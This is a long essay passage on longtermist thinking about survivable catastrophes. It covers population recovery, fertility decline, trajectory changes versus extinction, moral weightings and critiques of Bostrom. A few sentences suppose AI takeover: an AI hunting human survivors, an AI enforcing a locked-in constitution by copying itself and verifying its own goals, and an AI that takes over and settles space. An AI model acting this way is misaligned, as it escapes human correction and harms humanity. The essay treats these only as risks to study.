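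Constant returns in people and capital also require that land and minerals hardly matter to production. If natural resources account for a share γ of production, halving both people and capital raises output per survivor by a factor of 2^γ. The gain is 3.5% if the share is 5%, and 15% if it is 20%. In a Malthusian model, that higher output per survivor could help the population grow back. In a later summary, Alexandrie and Eden say that none of the three models predicts a recovery if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as everything else.

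A smaller population also produces fewer ideas. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) models this loss together with the advantage of sharing resources among fewer people. Its calibration suggests that the loss of ideas outweighs that advantage in the long run, leaving a smaller population poorer per person. The effect on births is unclear, because lower incomes leave parents with less to spend on children but also reduce the wages they give up to raise them.

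If a proportional loss of people and capital is permanent, a proportional gain should be too, however small. Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this with malaria. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, and the world has about $40,000 of capital per person, so saving a life and adding that person's share of capital would cost about $45,000. Spending $100 this way would add 0.0022 of a person to a population of 8 billion, and the population would stay larger by that proportion forever. If the future holds 10^24 lives, an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill, the long-run gain is 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending the same $100 on biosecurity would gain 200 million lives.

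Both calculations use the same figure for the future, 10^24, so the advantage of more than a thousandfold comes from the cost of saving present lives. In the biosecurity estimate, $100 lowers the risk of extinction by 2 × 10^-16, or about $62 million per present life saved. Bed nets with matching capital save one for $45,000. If both figures are right, actual spending is far from the balance that the long-term value ratio assumes. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme. It works only if the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, and they list cloning and mind uploading among the technologies that could make the model fail.

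### A population already heading down

The Barro-Becker calibration starts from a population that would otherwise hold steady, but demographers expect the real one to start shrinking this century. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears project that if every country's birth rate converged after 2100 on the 2020 American rate, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. That rate was 1.66 children per woman, and a stable population needs about 2.05. Other low birth rates give much the same result.

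| Children per woman, worldwide | Where that rate was normal in 2023 | Share of all human births already past | Year when annual births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2270 |

There were about 140 million births in 2022. Geruso and Spears worry that within a few centuries, population decline could leave humanity small enough for a lesser disaster to drive it extinct, or too small to sustain a complex economy. They don't expect the population to keep shrinking until only one couple is left.

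Their evidence that low birth rates last is fairly strong. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 at some point since the generation born in 1950, and it hasn't risen above 2 again in any of them. The demographers Raftery and Ševčíková, whom they cite, estimate a 90% chance that the world's birth rate stays below replacement until 2300.

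If the population is already shrinking, a catastrophe short of extinction resembles a jump forward in time. At the American rate, births would halve from 20 million to 10 million a year between 2345 and 2445. A disaster that killed half of humanity and left birth rates unchanged would therefore bring the decline forward by about a century, and one that killed 99% would bring it forward by six or seven centuries. Extinction would also prevent only 30 billion births, less than four times the number of people alive today, instead of the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's sum.

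*Population After a Catastrophe*, a report from the research group CEARCH, argues that a catastrophe might bring back large families, but only to a limited extent. More children would die, contraception would be scarce and pensions would disappear, all of which tend to raise birth rates. But attitudes to women's work, education and family size would change more slowly, so a woman who had planned on one or two children wouldn't suddenly want five.

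A population that fell to 1 billion could grow back to 8 billion in three generations if women had four children each who lived to adulthood, since it would double every generation. But no population boom on record has been that fast for that long. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, the same recovery would take about 2,000 years, and a recovery from 80 million to 8 billion would take about 4,400.

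The world last had 1 billion people in 1800, and its population then boomed because death rates fell well before birth rates did. According to the CEARCH report, survivors who rebuilt quickly would have a smaller boom. They would start with smaller families than people had in 1800, and in far less than 200 years they would return to present living standards and the low birth rates that go with them. The population would peak well below the 10 billion now expected and then start to shrink, leaving fewer people and less time to find a way to stop the decline.

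This argument is convincing for the first generation after the disaster but much less so for the fourth. People who grow up on a farm without pensions or reliable contraception may not share their great-grandmothers' idea of a normal family. According to the report, a society that lost its industry altogether would probably return to high birth rates. The population might therefore stay smaller for longer if industry survived than if everyone returned to farming, although the farming society might never industrialise again.

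### Reasons to expect a rebound

Over a long enough period, natural selection may restore high birth rates whatever the norms are now. People who want large families have more descendants, and some of those descendants inherit the preference through genes or upbringing. *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth* (Collins, 2011) describes a simulation in which a few people who care more about having many children than about investing in each one join a rich economy. Their descendants can multiply until the whole economy is back under Malthusian limits.

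For a group like that to grow without converts, its women must have enough children who stay in it. If F is the number of children per woman and h the fraction who keep the group's way of life, the condition is roughly

F × h > 2.05

A group that averages four children per woman grows if just over half of those children stay in it. With an average of 2.5, about 82% have to stay. Geruso and Spears doubt that either birth rates or the share who stay will be high enough. They say that a "high" birth rate used to mean six children per woman and now means about 2.5, and that children often leave the groups they grow up in. In countries with fewer than three children per woman, differences between groups raise the average birth rate by only about 4%, which would turn 1.66 into 1.73.

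In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf accuses Spears and Geruso's book, published after *With a Whimper*, of dismissing out of hand the possibility that future generations will want something different. The charge doesn't apply to *With a Whimper* itself, which allows for a 10% chance of a reversal by 2300. But Karpf has a point about longer periods, because the evidence covers only a few decades in each of the 27 countries, which is too little to extrapolate to the next thousand years.

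Much of this dispute is about timing. Geruso and Spears cite a simulation in which a very fertile minority would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's birth rate. They are right that a lot could go wrong in that time. For Parfit's argument, though, seven centuries is a short delay, since humanity might last another billion years. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, humanity has a 93% chance of surviving the seven centuries that selection would need to raise the birth rate. If selection needed 100,000 years, the chance would be only 0.004%.

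Machines could bring back resource limits sooner. Alexandrie and Eden mention that AI might lead to rapid growth in machine labour until energy or land runs short. If digital minds are possible and their lives count, their numbers would depend on computing power instead of births, and people could replace lost ones as fast as they could build the hardware. A pandemic might then make almost no difference to the long-run population, and even a war would matter mainly because of the industry it destroyed. Geruso and Spears reply that nobody should be confident that such technology will arrive before the number of scientists and engineers dwindles. That worry is weaker if AI does most of the research.

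On the total view, an analyst who can't tell which model is right should weight each model's ratio by the number of people who would live if that model were right, as well as by its probability. A future with more people counts for more, and Alexandrie and Eden concede that Malthusian futures could dominate the calculation for this reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity dwindles after another 30 billion births, and a 10% chance that it grows to its resource limits and 10^16 people eventually live. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity has a ratio of 1 in the first future and 0 in the second. Averaging by probability alone gives a ratio of 0.9. Weighting by lives as well gives about 0.00003, because almost all of the expected lives are in the future where the population recovers.

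That tiny figure depends on the catastrophe leaving the chance of the larger future at 10%. If the chance fell to 9%, because fewer people were left to develop the technology or because the survivors never rebuilt industry, the long-run loss would be a tenth of all expected lives and the ratio would return to 0.2.

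## Judging whether a recovered civilisation would be better or worse

Even if the survivors of a nuclear war fully rebuilt their population and industry, the war could still affect the rest of history. The rebuilt world might have different governments and values, and be more or less careful with dangerous technologies. Belfield, who thought a permanent collapse unlikely, considered these differences more important than the chance of recovery.

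### Two schools of thought

Nick Beckstead worked on global catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making project linked to the charity evaluator GiveWell. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), he divided disasters into those that kill hundreds of millions of people (level 1) and those that kill everyone (level 2). He also described two schools of thought among people who care most about humanity's long-run potential.

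One school focuses almost entirely on level 2 events because it expects humanity to recover from anything less with about the same prospects. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic would leave enough survivors to continue the species, for instance people in bunkers stocked with food and medicine. He thought AI might be the most urgent risk because a superintelligent AI could hunt down the survivors.

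Beckstead took the other view, which he called "dual focus". He thought recovery from a level 1 event significantly more likely than not. But level 1 events are far more likely than level 2 events, so even a modest chance of lasting harm would put the total risk from each "in the same rough ballpark". He thought AI might be an exception.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts help to show why. By the superforecasters' medians, a nuclear catastrophe that leaves survivors is about 53 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The two risks would therefore reduce the future's expected value equally if the survivable catastrophe's average long-run loss were only 1.9% of the loss from extinction. For AI, a survivable catastrophe is less than five times as likely as extinction, so its average long-run loss would have to be 22% of the loss from extinction.

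Carl Shulman, commenting on Beckstead's post, agreed about the totals but questioned what they imply for a donor. He argued that governments give little extra priority to the versions of a disaster that could kill everyone, so the best unfunded projects might still be those aimed at preventing or surviving them. Beckstead replied that engineered pandemics, geoengineering and AI misuse got very little attention in both their extinction-level and less severe forms. He thought Shulman's point was strongest for disaster shelters, but his earlier research had found limited scope for more of them.

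### How the rebuilt world could be worse

Beckstead's case for lasting harm starts from the fact that historians don't agree on why science, living standards, democracy and religious tolerance have all advanced unusually fast in the past few centuries. David Christian, one of the historians he consulted, thought some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. He pointed to four parts of the world that developed along similar lines despite having little contact with one another. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought instead that the industrial revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics.

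If Christian is right, survivors would probably get technology back, but that wouldn't guarantee the return of democracy or of the movements that abolished slavery and won rights for women. Beckstead guessed that there was even less agreement about whether this kind of progress was inevitable. In most studies of recovery, a world that regained its factories but not this progress would count as fully recovered.

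Much would depend on which states survived. Beckstead worried that a catastrophe could weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones. The largest war modelled in Xia's famine study hits Russia and China as well as the United States and its allies, so the bombing itself wouldn't clearly favour dictatorships. Years of hunger and emergency rule might, even in countries that weren't bombed.

Relations between states could also get worse. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. Beckstead feared that a similar programme in a more violent world with better technology could lead to a level 2 event. Colin Rust, another commenter, pointed out that crises tend to cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 flu and the Second World War.

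A long stall in science would add to the danger because people can keep using and spreading old weapons after they stop inventing defences. Models of repeated collapse, such as those in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, can represent this as a longer or riskier time of perils.

Beckstead's last worry was about who would develop the next powerful technologies. He thought AI would be much more likely to be disastrous if less capable scientists developed it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

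A catastrophe would pose a different danger if it came after people had learned to make advanced AI safe, because survivors might have to solve that problem again. In forum comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt suggests comparing how much survivors would forget about building AI with how much they would forget about alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Losing only the alignment knowledge looks like the worst case, though he wonders whether knowing how to build AI would make alignment easier to rediscover. He also thinks a setback of just ten years could force humanity to repeat much of the dangerous period.

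Matt Putz is more hopeful. He expects survivors to try very hard to recover what people know today, perhaps by deciphering old hard drives, especially once they were again close to building advanced AI.

### Whether disaster teaches caution

A catastrophe could also leave humanity wiser. Beckstead considered three versions of this idea and thought that none of them outweighed the dangers.

The simplest argument that a recovered civilisation would be better is that people would take a level 1 event as a warning. People still cite the 1918 flu when they argue for better defences against pandemics. But Beckstead saw much less sign that the flu made anyone more careful about nuclear weapons, and he suspected that people learn only about the kind of disaster they have just had. A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, replied that a catastrophe caused by a failure of cooperation might teach the more general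 lesson that states have to cooperate. Beckstead doubted it, because such failures have contributed to many devastating wars without making it much easier to cooperate on climate change. The years after 1945 fit either view, since governments founded the United Nations but some of them then built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

Disaster might also end bad institutions. Rust's example was the Black Death, after which land was plentiful in western Europe, wages rose and serfdom nearly disappeared. Beckstead answered that the plague struck before rapid progress began, so it can't show that rapid progress would survive such a shock. He is right, but the plague is still good evidence that mass death can weaken an oppressive system. The plague made workers scarce while leaving the fields intact, which a pandemic might do again but a nuclear winter would not. The gains were also limited,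 since peasants faced hunger again once the population grew back.

The third possibility is that a catastrophe would delay dangerous technologies more than it delayed social progress, giving people more time to mature. Beckstead saw no reason to expect social progress to suffer less. He also thought most preparation gets easier as a technology approaches, so extra decades of warning would be worth less than good institutions at the critical moment. He considered the conditions of 2015 favourable by historical standards and was uneasy about "rocking the boat". That argument is weaker for anyone who thinks today's institutions are handling new technology badly, since they would see less value in preserving current conditions.

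None of these cases is close to the scale of a level 1 event in the modern world. By Beckstead's figures, the world wars and the 1918 flu each killed at most 5% of humanity. These cases make both lasting harm and lasting improvement plausible, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of either.

### Bostrom's rule and the all-or-nothing future

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A rebuilt world that is permanently 10% worse still counts as OK. A war's effect on governments and values therefore matters only if it changes the chance of such a catastrophe.

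Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that much smaller changes might also last. For example, the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to alter. Beckstead called lasting shifts in the course of history "trajectory changes". He argued that preventing an existential catastrophe is only an extreme example, and that nobody had shown it was the most effective one to work on.

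In a reply published with the post, Bostrom joked that philosophers could keep weakening a principle until it amounted to "do what is best" and was useless. He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall into "very good ones and very bad ones", and that many good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. But he accepted that in some scenarios, values and coordination might make the long-run outcome better or worse by degrees.

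MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their precise version, possible futures cluster around either a very high value or a value close to zero, and no action can move them anywhere else. They consider three defences of this assumption.

One defence, from Bostrom, is that any society above some moral threshold will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. A more elaborate version holds that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would end up devoting most of their resources to it. But their idea of doing good might be to build endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as when many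 people each want to be the richest.

Another defence is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that most free and prosperous societies would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi find it much harder to believe that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. A hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so futures in which humanity survives could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

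The last defence is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make other futures nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups might divide up space, and that only some would use their share in the best way. The future could then have 20% or 70% of its possible value, depending on how much those groups controlled. A survivable war could change that percentage by changing which groups exist and how powerful they are. Its effect would be smaller if thousands of groups shared the resources and their differences averaged out.

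### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To measure what maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. The subscript x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. If an existential catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, the action's value relative to the baseline is

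(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term, existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, comes from making the surviving future better or worse. Maxipok is based only on the first, and under Dichotomy the second is always close to zero.

In their main example, new bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 100, then

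- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1
- trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The world government lowers expected value from 99 to 95, although it is the better choice under maxipok. It would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the 1% risk came back every century for at least six centuries, because the total risk over six centuries would be nearly 6%.

The same formula works for an event that humanity survives, such as a nuclear war, with peace as the baseline. Suppose that humanity has an 85% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if there is peace, and that the future is worth 100 if it does. The expected value is then 85. The other inputs in this table are also illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them.

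| Effect of the war on the rebuilt world | P | K | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later technologies are more dangerous | 80% | 100 | −5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Governments and values are worse | 85% | 90 | 0 | −8.5 | 0.10 |
| Both | 80% | 90 | −5 | −8 | 0.15 |
| People are more careful, but governments and values are worse | 88% | 90 | +3 | −8.8 | 0.07 |

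An analyst who followed maxipok strictly would count nothing in the third row and only 5 of the 13 points lost in the fourth. In the last row, the analyst would conclude that the war had improved humanity's prospects.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a broader focus on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. A war like the one in the fourth row would qualify, because cutting its probability by one percentage point would raise expected value by 0.13 points, or about 0.15%.

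### A rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi treat maxipok as a claim that could be false. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues that one counterexample isn't enough to reject maxipok, and that critics need to offer practical guidance that would lead to better choices.

He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the things that could become locked in and lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Preventing them would then count as reducing existential risk, and cases like the world government, which would make the future only 5% worse, would be rare.

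This is a good defence of maxipok as a guide to everyday priorities. It is less help with a survivable catastrophe, because an analyst can't use the rule to work out whether the regimes and values that follow would be 5% worse or 95% worse. Someone who assumes the difference is either negligible or total has assumed an answer to the hardest part of the question.

### Whether the effects would wash out

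Another argument for maxipok is that a war could make the world 10% worse, but the effect would not last. Empires, ideologies and dictators come and go, and after a few thousand years nobody may be able to tell that the war took place. Extinction would be the exception, because it is permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that, if that is right, it supports a narrower rule than maxipok. Only the end of civilisation would have permanent effects, so it would no longer be worth worrying about a permanent dictatorship, or about an AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation.

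They also think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen. An AI system could enforce a constitution forever, since it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. Or groups could settle different star systems, which might be so easy to defend that the first division of space became permanent.

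A temporary advantage could then become permanent. In one of their examples, a dictator takes power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and still holds power when advanced AI arrives. An emergency government formed after a catastrophe could keep power in the same way.

The long-run harm from a war depends heavily on whether its effects become locked in, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a war makes the world 10% worse, this effect halves every century, and humanity has a million years ahead of it. The total loss is equivalent to about 14 normal years, or 0.0014% of the future. If there is instead a one in ten chance that the full effect becomes locked in before it fades, the expected loss rises to about 1% of the future, roughly 700 times as much. For a war's effect on values and governments, it therefore matters how soon afterwards the survivors develop technologies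 that could make a regime permanent. If that took a thousand years, most of the effect might have faded by then.

### Why longtermists now attend less to extinction

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, used to focus on events that would kill everyone. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that many now worry more about outcomes that leave people alive, particularly a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She suggests three changes in the world that could justify this. AI systems understand human goals better than many people had expected. AI has improved quickly but not overnight, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it. And American politics is in a worse state than longtermists had hoped at this stage.

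Hutchinson isn't sure that these reasons account for the whole shift. Worries about concentrated power are easier to share with people who don't think about the far future, and the boardroom struggles at OpenAI made those worries more vivid. She also has a strong intuition that most attempts to influence the distant future have effects that fade over time, though she is unsure how far to trust it in a world that advanced AI has transformed.

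In a comment on her post, MacAskill gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure is so low partly because he would expect an AI that took over to settle space itself. He also thinks that if a pandemic killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

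If the successors had an even chance of building a future as good as humanity's, human extinction would destroy only about half of the expected value. The long-run loss from a survivable war would then be roughly twice as large relative to the loss from extinction.

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, questioned whether extinction is special. He argued that preventing it now has a huge long-run effect only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Most people who expect that to happen think space settlement will bring it about, but settlements that preserved humanity might also preserve its ideas and institutions.

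There is little hard evidence of how far opinion has moved. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit in February 2026 and warned that they might not be typical. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, ahead of misaligned AI, and biological risks fifth. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), an earlier forum debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the future, one participant thought that the future was probably good but not robustly so, and that improving it seemed the safer bet if anyone could work out how to do it.

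Most of this shift is from one danger of AI to another, so it doesn't mean that longtermists now give more weight to wars or pandemics that kill billions. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) includes a section on preventing catastrophes short of extinction. But people who worry about lock-in have reason to care about such catastrophes mainly because they affect who holds power afterwards, and on that basis a coup that killed nobody could matter more than a war that killed a billion.

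## Choosing how much present suffering and future lives count

Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, because they may differ on whose lives count and how much. They can measure their disagreement by comparing a catastrophe that kills 90% of humanity, after which the survivors recover, with one that kills everyone.

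### The same two outcomes under five moral views

Suppose 8 billion people are alive with an average of 40 years left, and humanity would stay at that size for a million years without a catastrophe. After the 90% catastrophe, the population recovers linearly over 500 years, and the survivors live as well as people do now. Three of the five views are easy to quantify.

| Moral view | Years of life lost when the first 90% die | Further years lost when the last 10% die | Greater loss |
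|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1.8 trillion | 7,998 trillion | The last 10%, by more than 4,000 times |
| Person-affecting view | 288 billion | 32 billion | The first 90%, by 9 times |
| Total view with a 1% annual time discount | 577 billion | 223 billion | The first 90%, by 2.6 times |

On the total view, the 90% catastrophe initially leaves the world 7.2 billion people short, and this shortfall shrinks to zero over 500 years. It averages 3.6 billion people over that period, for a total loss of 1.8 trillion years of life. Extinction loses all 8,000 trillion years. On the person-affecting view, the only loss that counts is the 40 years each living person would otherwise have had, so the deaths of the last 10% of people are together a ninth as bad as the deaths of the first 90%.

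A pure time discount makes a year of life count for less the later it comes, simply because it comes later. At a rate d of 1%, a year of life t years from now has a weight of e^(−0.01t), and the whole future of 8 billion people is worth only 800 billion present years. If recovery takes R years, the loss from the 90% catastrophe is

7.2 billion × [1/d − (1 − e^(−dR)) / (d²R)]

With R at 500, this is 7.2 billion × (100 − 19.9), or 577 billion. If the rate is below about 0.4% a year, the last 10% of deaths are again the greater loss.

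Economists often discount future benefits by several percent a year, partly because those benefits may never arrive. Discounting for time alone is harder to defend. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers can't see why the date of a benefit should affect its importance. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

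Some people give extra weight to the worst off, but this changes little if future people count. Even if every year lost in the 90% catastrophe counted ten times, the total would be 18 trillion years, still far less than 7,998 trillion. However, a person who never exists isn't badly off. Someone who gives priority only to people who actually exist will care most about those who starve or live on in the ruins. They will agree with the person-affecting view that the first 90% of deaths are the greater loss.

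A suffering-focused view can reverse the order. If only suffering counts, a painless extinction would be better than no catastrophe, because it would prevent all the suffering of the next million years. The 90% catastrophe would add the suffering of a famine or a plague and leave nearly all the later suffering in place.

Milder versions give a bad year more weight than a good one. Suppose one year of life in twenty is bad, so that there are nineteen good years for each bad one. Someone who gives bad years ten times the weight of good ones would still consider extinction uniquely bad, and would stop considering it bad only if that weight passed nineteen. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) allows for such views. If it really were better not to exist, he writes, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster.

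These rankings of outcomes don't determine what people are morally allowed to do. Someone who thinks a painless extinction would be the better outcome can still believe that killing people is wrong.

### A brutal collapse and a painless extinction

The survivors are unlikely to live as well as people do now. Suppose the population stays at 800 million and lives in misery for 10,000 years before civilisation recovers, and that each year of life in that period is half as bad as a normal year is good. The misery cancels out 4 trillion good years of life (800 million × 10,000 × 0.5). On the total view, a recovered population of 8 billion would make up for that in 500 years, so the collapse is worse than a painless extinction only if recovery never comes or doesn't last that long.

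On a person-affecting view, a recovery in 10,000 years is irrelevant. The collapse spares 800 million people who would die in the extinction, giving them at most 32 billion more years of life in total. But the 7.2 billion people who die in the collapse may die of hunger or radiation sickness. If that suffering is as bad for each of them as losing another four and a half years of life, it outweighs the survivors' gain. If the survivors are miserable, the collapse is worse than extinction even if all its victims die painlessly.

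A 1% time discount also makes the collapse worse. The misery begins at once and amounts to a loss of 40 billion present years, while a recovery 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing, however long or happy it is.

Giving priority to the worst off can change whether it is better for the survivors of a collapse to exist. Suppose that after a collapse, 70% of people have lives worth 10 units of wellbeing and 30% have lives worth −10. The average is 4, so on the total view it is better that this population exists. If lives below zero count three times as much, the average becomes −2, and a painless extinction would be better unless a good enough recovery followed. On the strictest suffering-focused view, the collapse is worse than painless extinction whether or not a recovery follows.

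Extinction seems less bad in these comparisons largely because the extinction in the example is painless. The hazards that forecasters worry about would mostly kill people by disease, burns or hunger, and extinction by those means would cause at least as much initial suffering as the collapse.

### Astronomical waste

On the total view, the last 10% of deaths matter even more if humanity could one day leave the Earth. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives might then be at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at a time. If people could instead build computers that use each star's energy to perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the computers could run 10^38 minds at a time. Even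 on the lower figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

These numbers seem to recommend developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A standard utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should put safety far ahead of speed. (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* points out that people now mostly use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands at all, although Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.)

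By the same arithmetic, a collapse that delays settlement by 1,000 years and does no other lasting harm is only as bad as adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Almost all of that harm comes from the delay, because the deaths of 7.2 billion people are equivalent to less than a thousandth of a second of delay.

Bostrom says the argument also works for people who count friendship, noble character or beauty as part of wellbeing, so long as one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too. He thinks it can allow for some time discounting, though a constant rate of 1% a year would make galaxies millions of light years away worth almost nothing.

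He wrote that, for people who care only about those alive now, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, unless some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. The person-affecting case for early superintelligence also uses this idea.

### The "mere ripples" remark

Bostrom's most notorious phrase comes from the 2002 paper, which lists disasters including both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. Bostrom wrote that these were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He argued that they had made little difference to how much people have suffered or enjoyed life overall, and hadn't decided what becomes of humanity in the long run.

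He was explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Humanity learned to cope with wars and epidemics by trial and error, which doesn't work against a disaster that can happen only once. Earlier in the paper, he wrote that calling a global risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". His examples of endurable but extremely horrible events included a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade.

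So Bostrom wasn't saying that the victims don't matter, but his reasons are still open to question. The suffering in the world wars looks insignificant only when compared with the whole of human history or an enormous future. A later version of the passage, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, supports the remark only with the claim about humanity's long-term fate. That claim is uncertain too, because nobody knows how differently history would have gone without the wars or the Black Death.

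### Who makes the argument and who would suffer

Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the remark in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres argues that such reasoning gives people a "moral excuse" to minimise atrocities, because if nearly all value lies in the far future, a disaster that kills billions hardly matters so long as humanity recovers. Torres also quotes another paper, in which Bostrom called a recoverable breakdown of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

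Torres describes a choice between two buttons. One saves a million people alive today. The other raises by a millionth of one percentage point the chance that 100 trillion future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill had calculated that a reduction in extinction risk of that size would be as valuable as saving a million lives. Torres hopes readers would not be indifferent between the two buttons.

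The Current Affairs essay also objects that the people who fund and promote these ideas are unlikely to suffer the consequences. The super-rich would be harmed least by climate change, and some own remote retreats. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar case from inside the field. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They criticise researchers for defining existential risk by the loss of future value, so that the suffering and death of existing people is not the tragedy to avert. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of equal and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential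 catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp think few people share the beliefs behind this approach, which are total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for humans to become more than human). In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its funding. The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) adds that the approach suits the interests of elites who are also contributing to the risks.

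Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small group would decide which risks everyone else has to run. They want citizens to deliberate about those choices and researchers to study the causes of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction. They also cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born.

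Defenders of longtermism reply that Torres quotes selectively. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that Torres quotes a sentence in which Bostrom puts lowering existential risk ahead of every other goal, but leaves out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". This is a fair complaint, since Bostrom goes on to give people with other moral views a different answer. But a standard utilitarian still has to accept the ranking that Torres finds appalling.

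Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work by Ord, Greaves, MacAskill and others avoids them. Cremer and Kemp agree that Ord's version is more moderate. Ord thinks large survivable disasters deserve some resources because they could raise existential risk later. But this reasoning justifies preventing a billion deaths by what might follow from them, which is close to what the critics objected to. The calculation behind the two buttons also comes from Greaves and MacAskill, so the newer work hasn't entirely escaped the objection.

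The wealth and safety of those who defend the total view are a reason to distrust a decision that only such people have made, particularly if it leaves others exposed to a famine, but they can't show that the view is false. A longtermist could answer that future people have even less say than today's poor, and couldn't take part in a vote among the living.

### If the danger never ends

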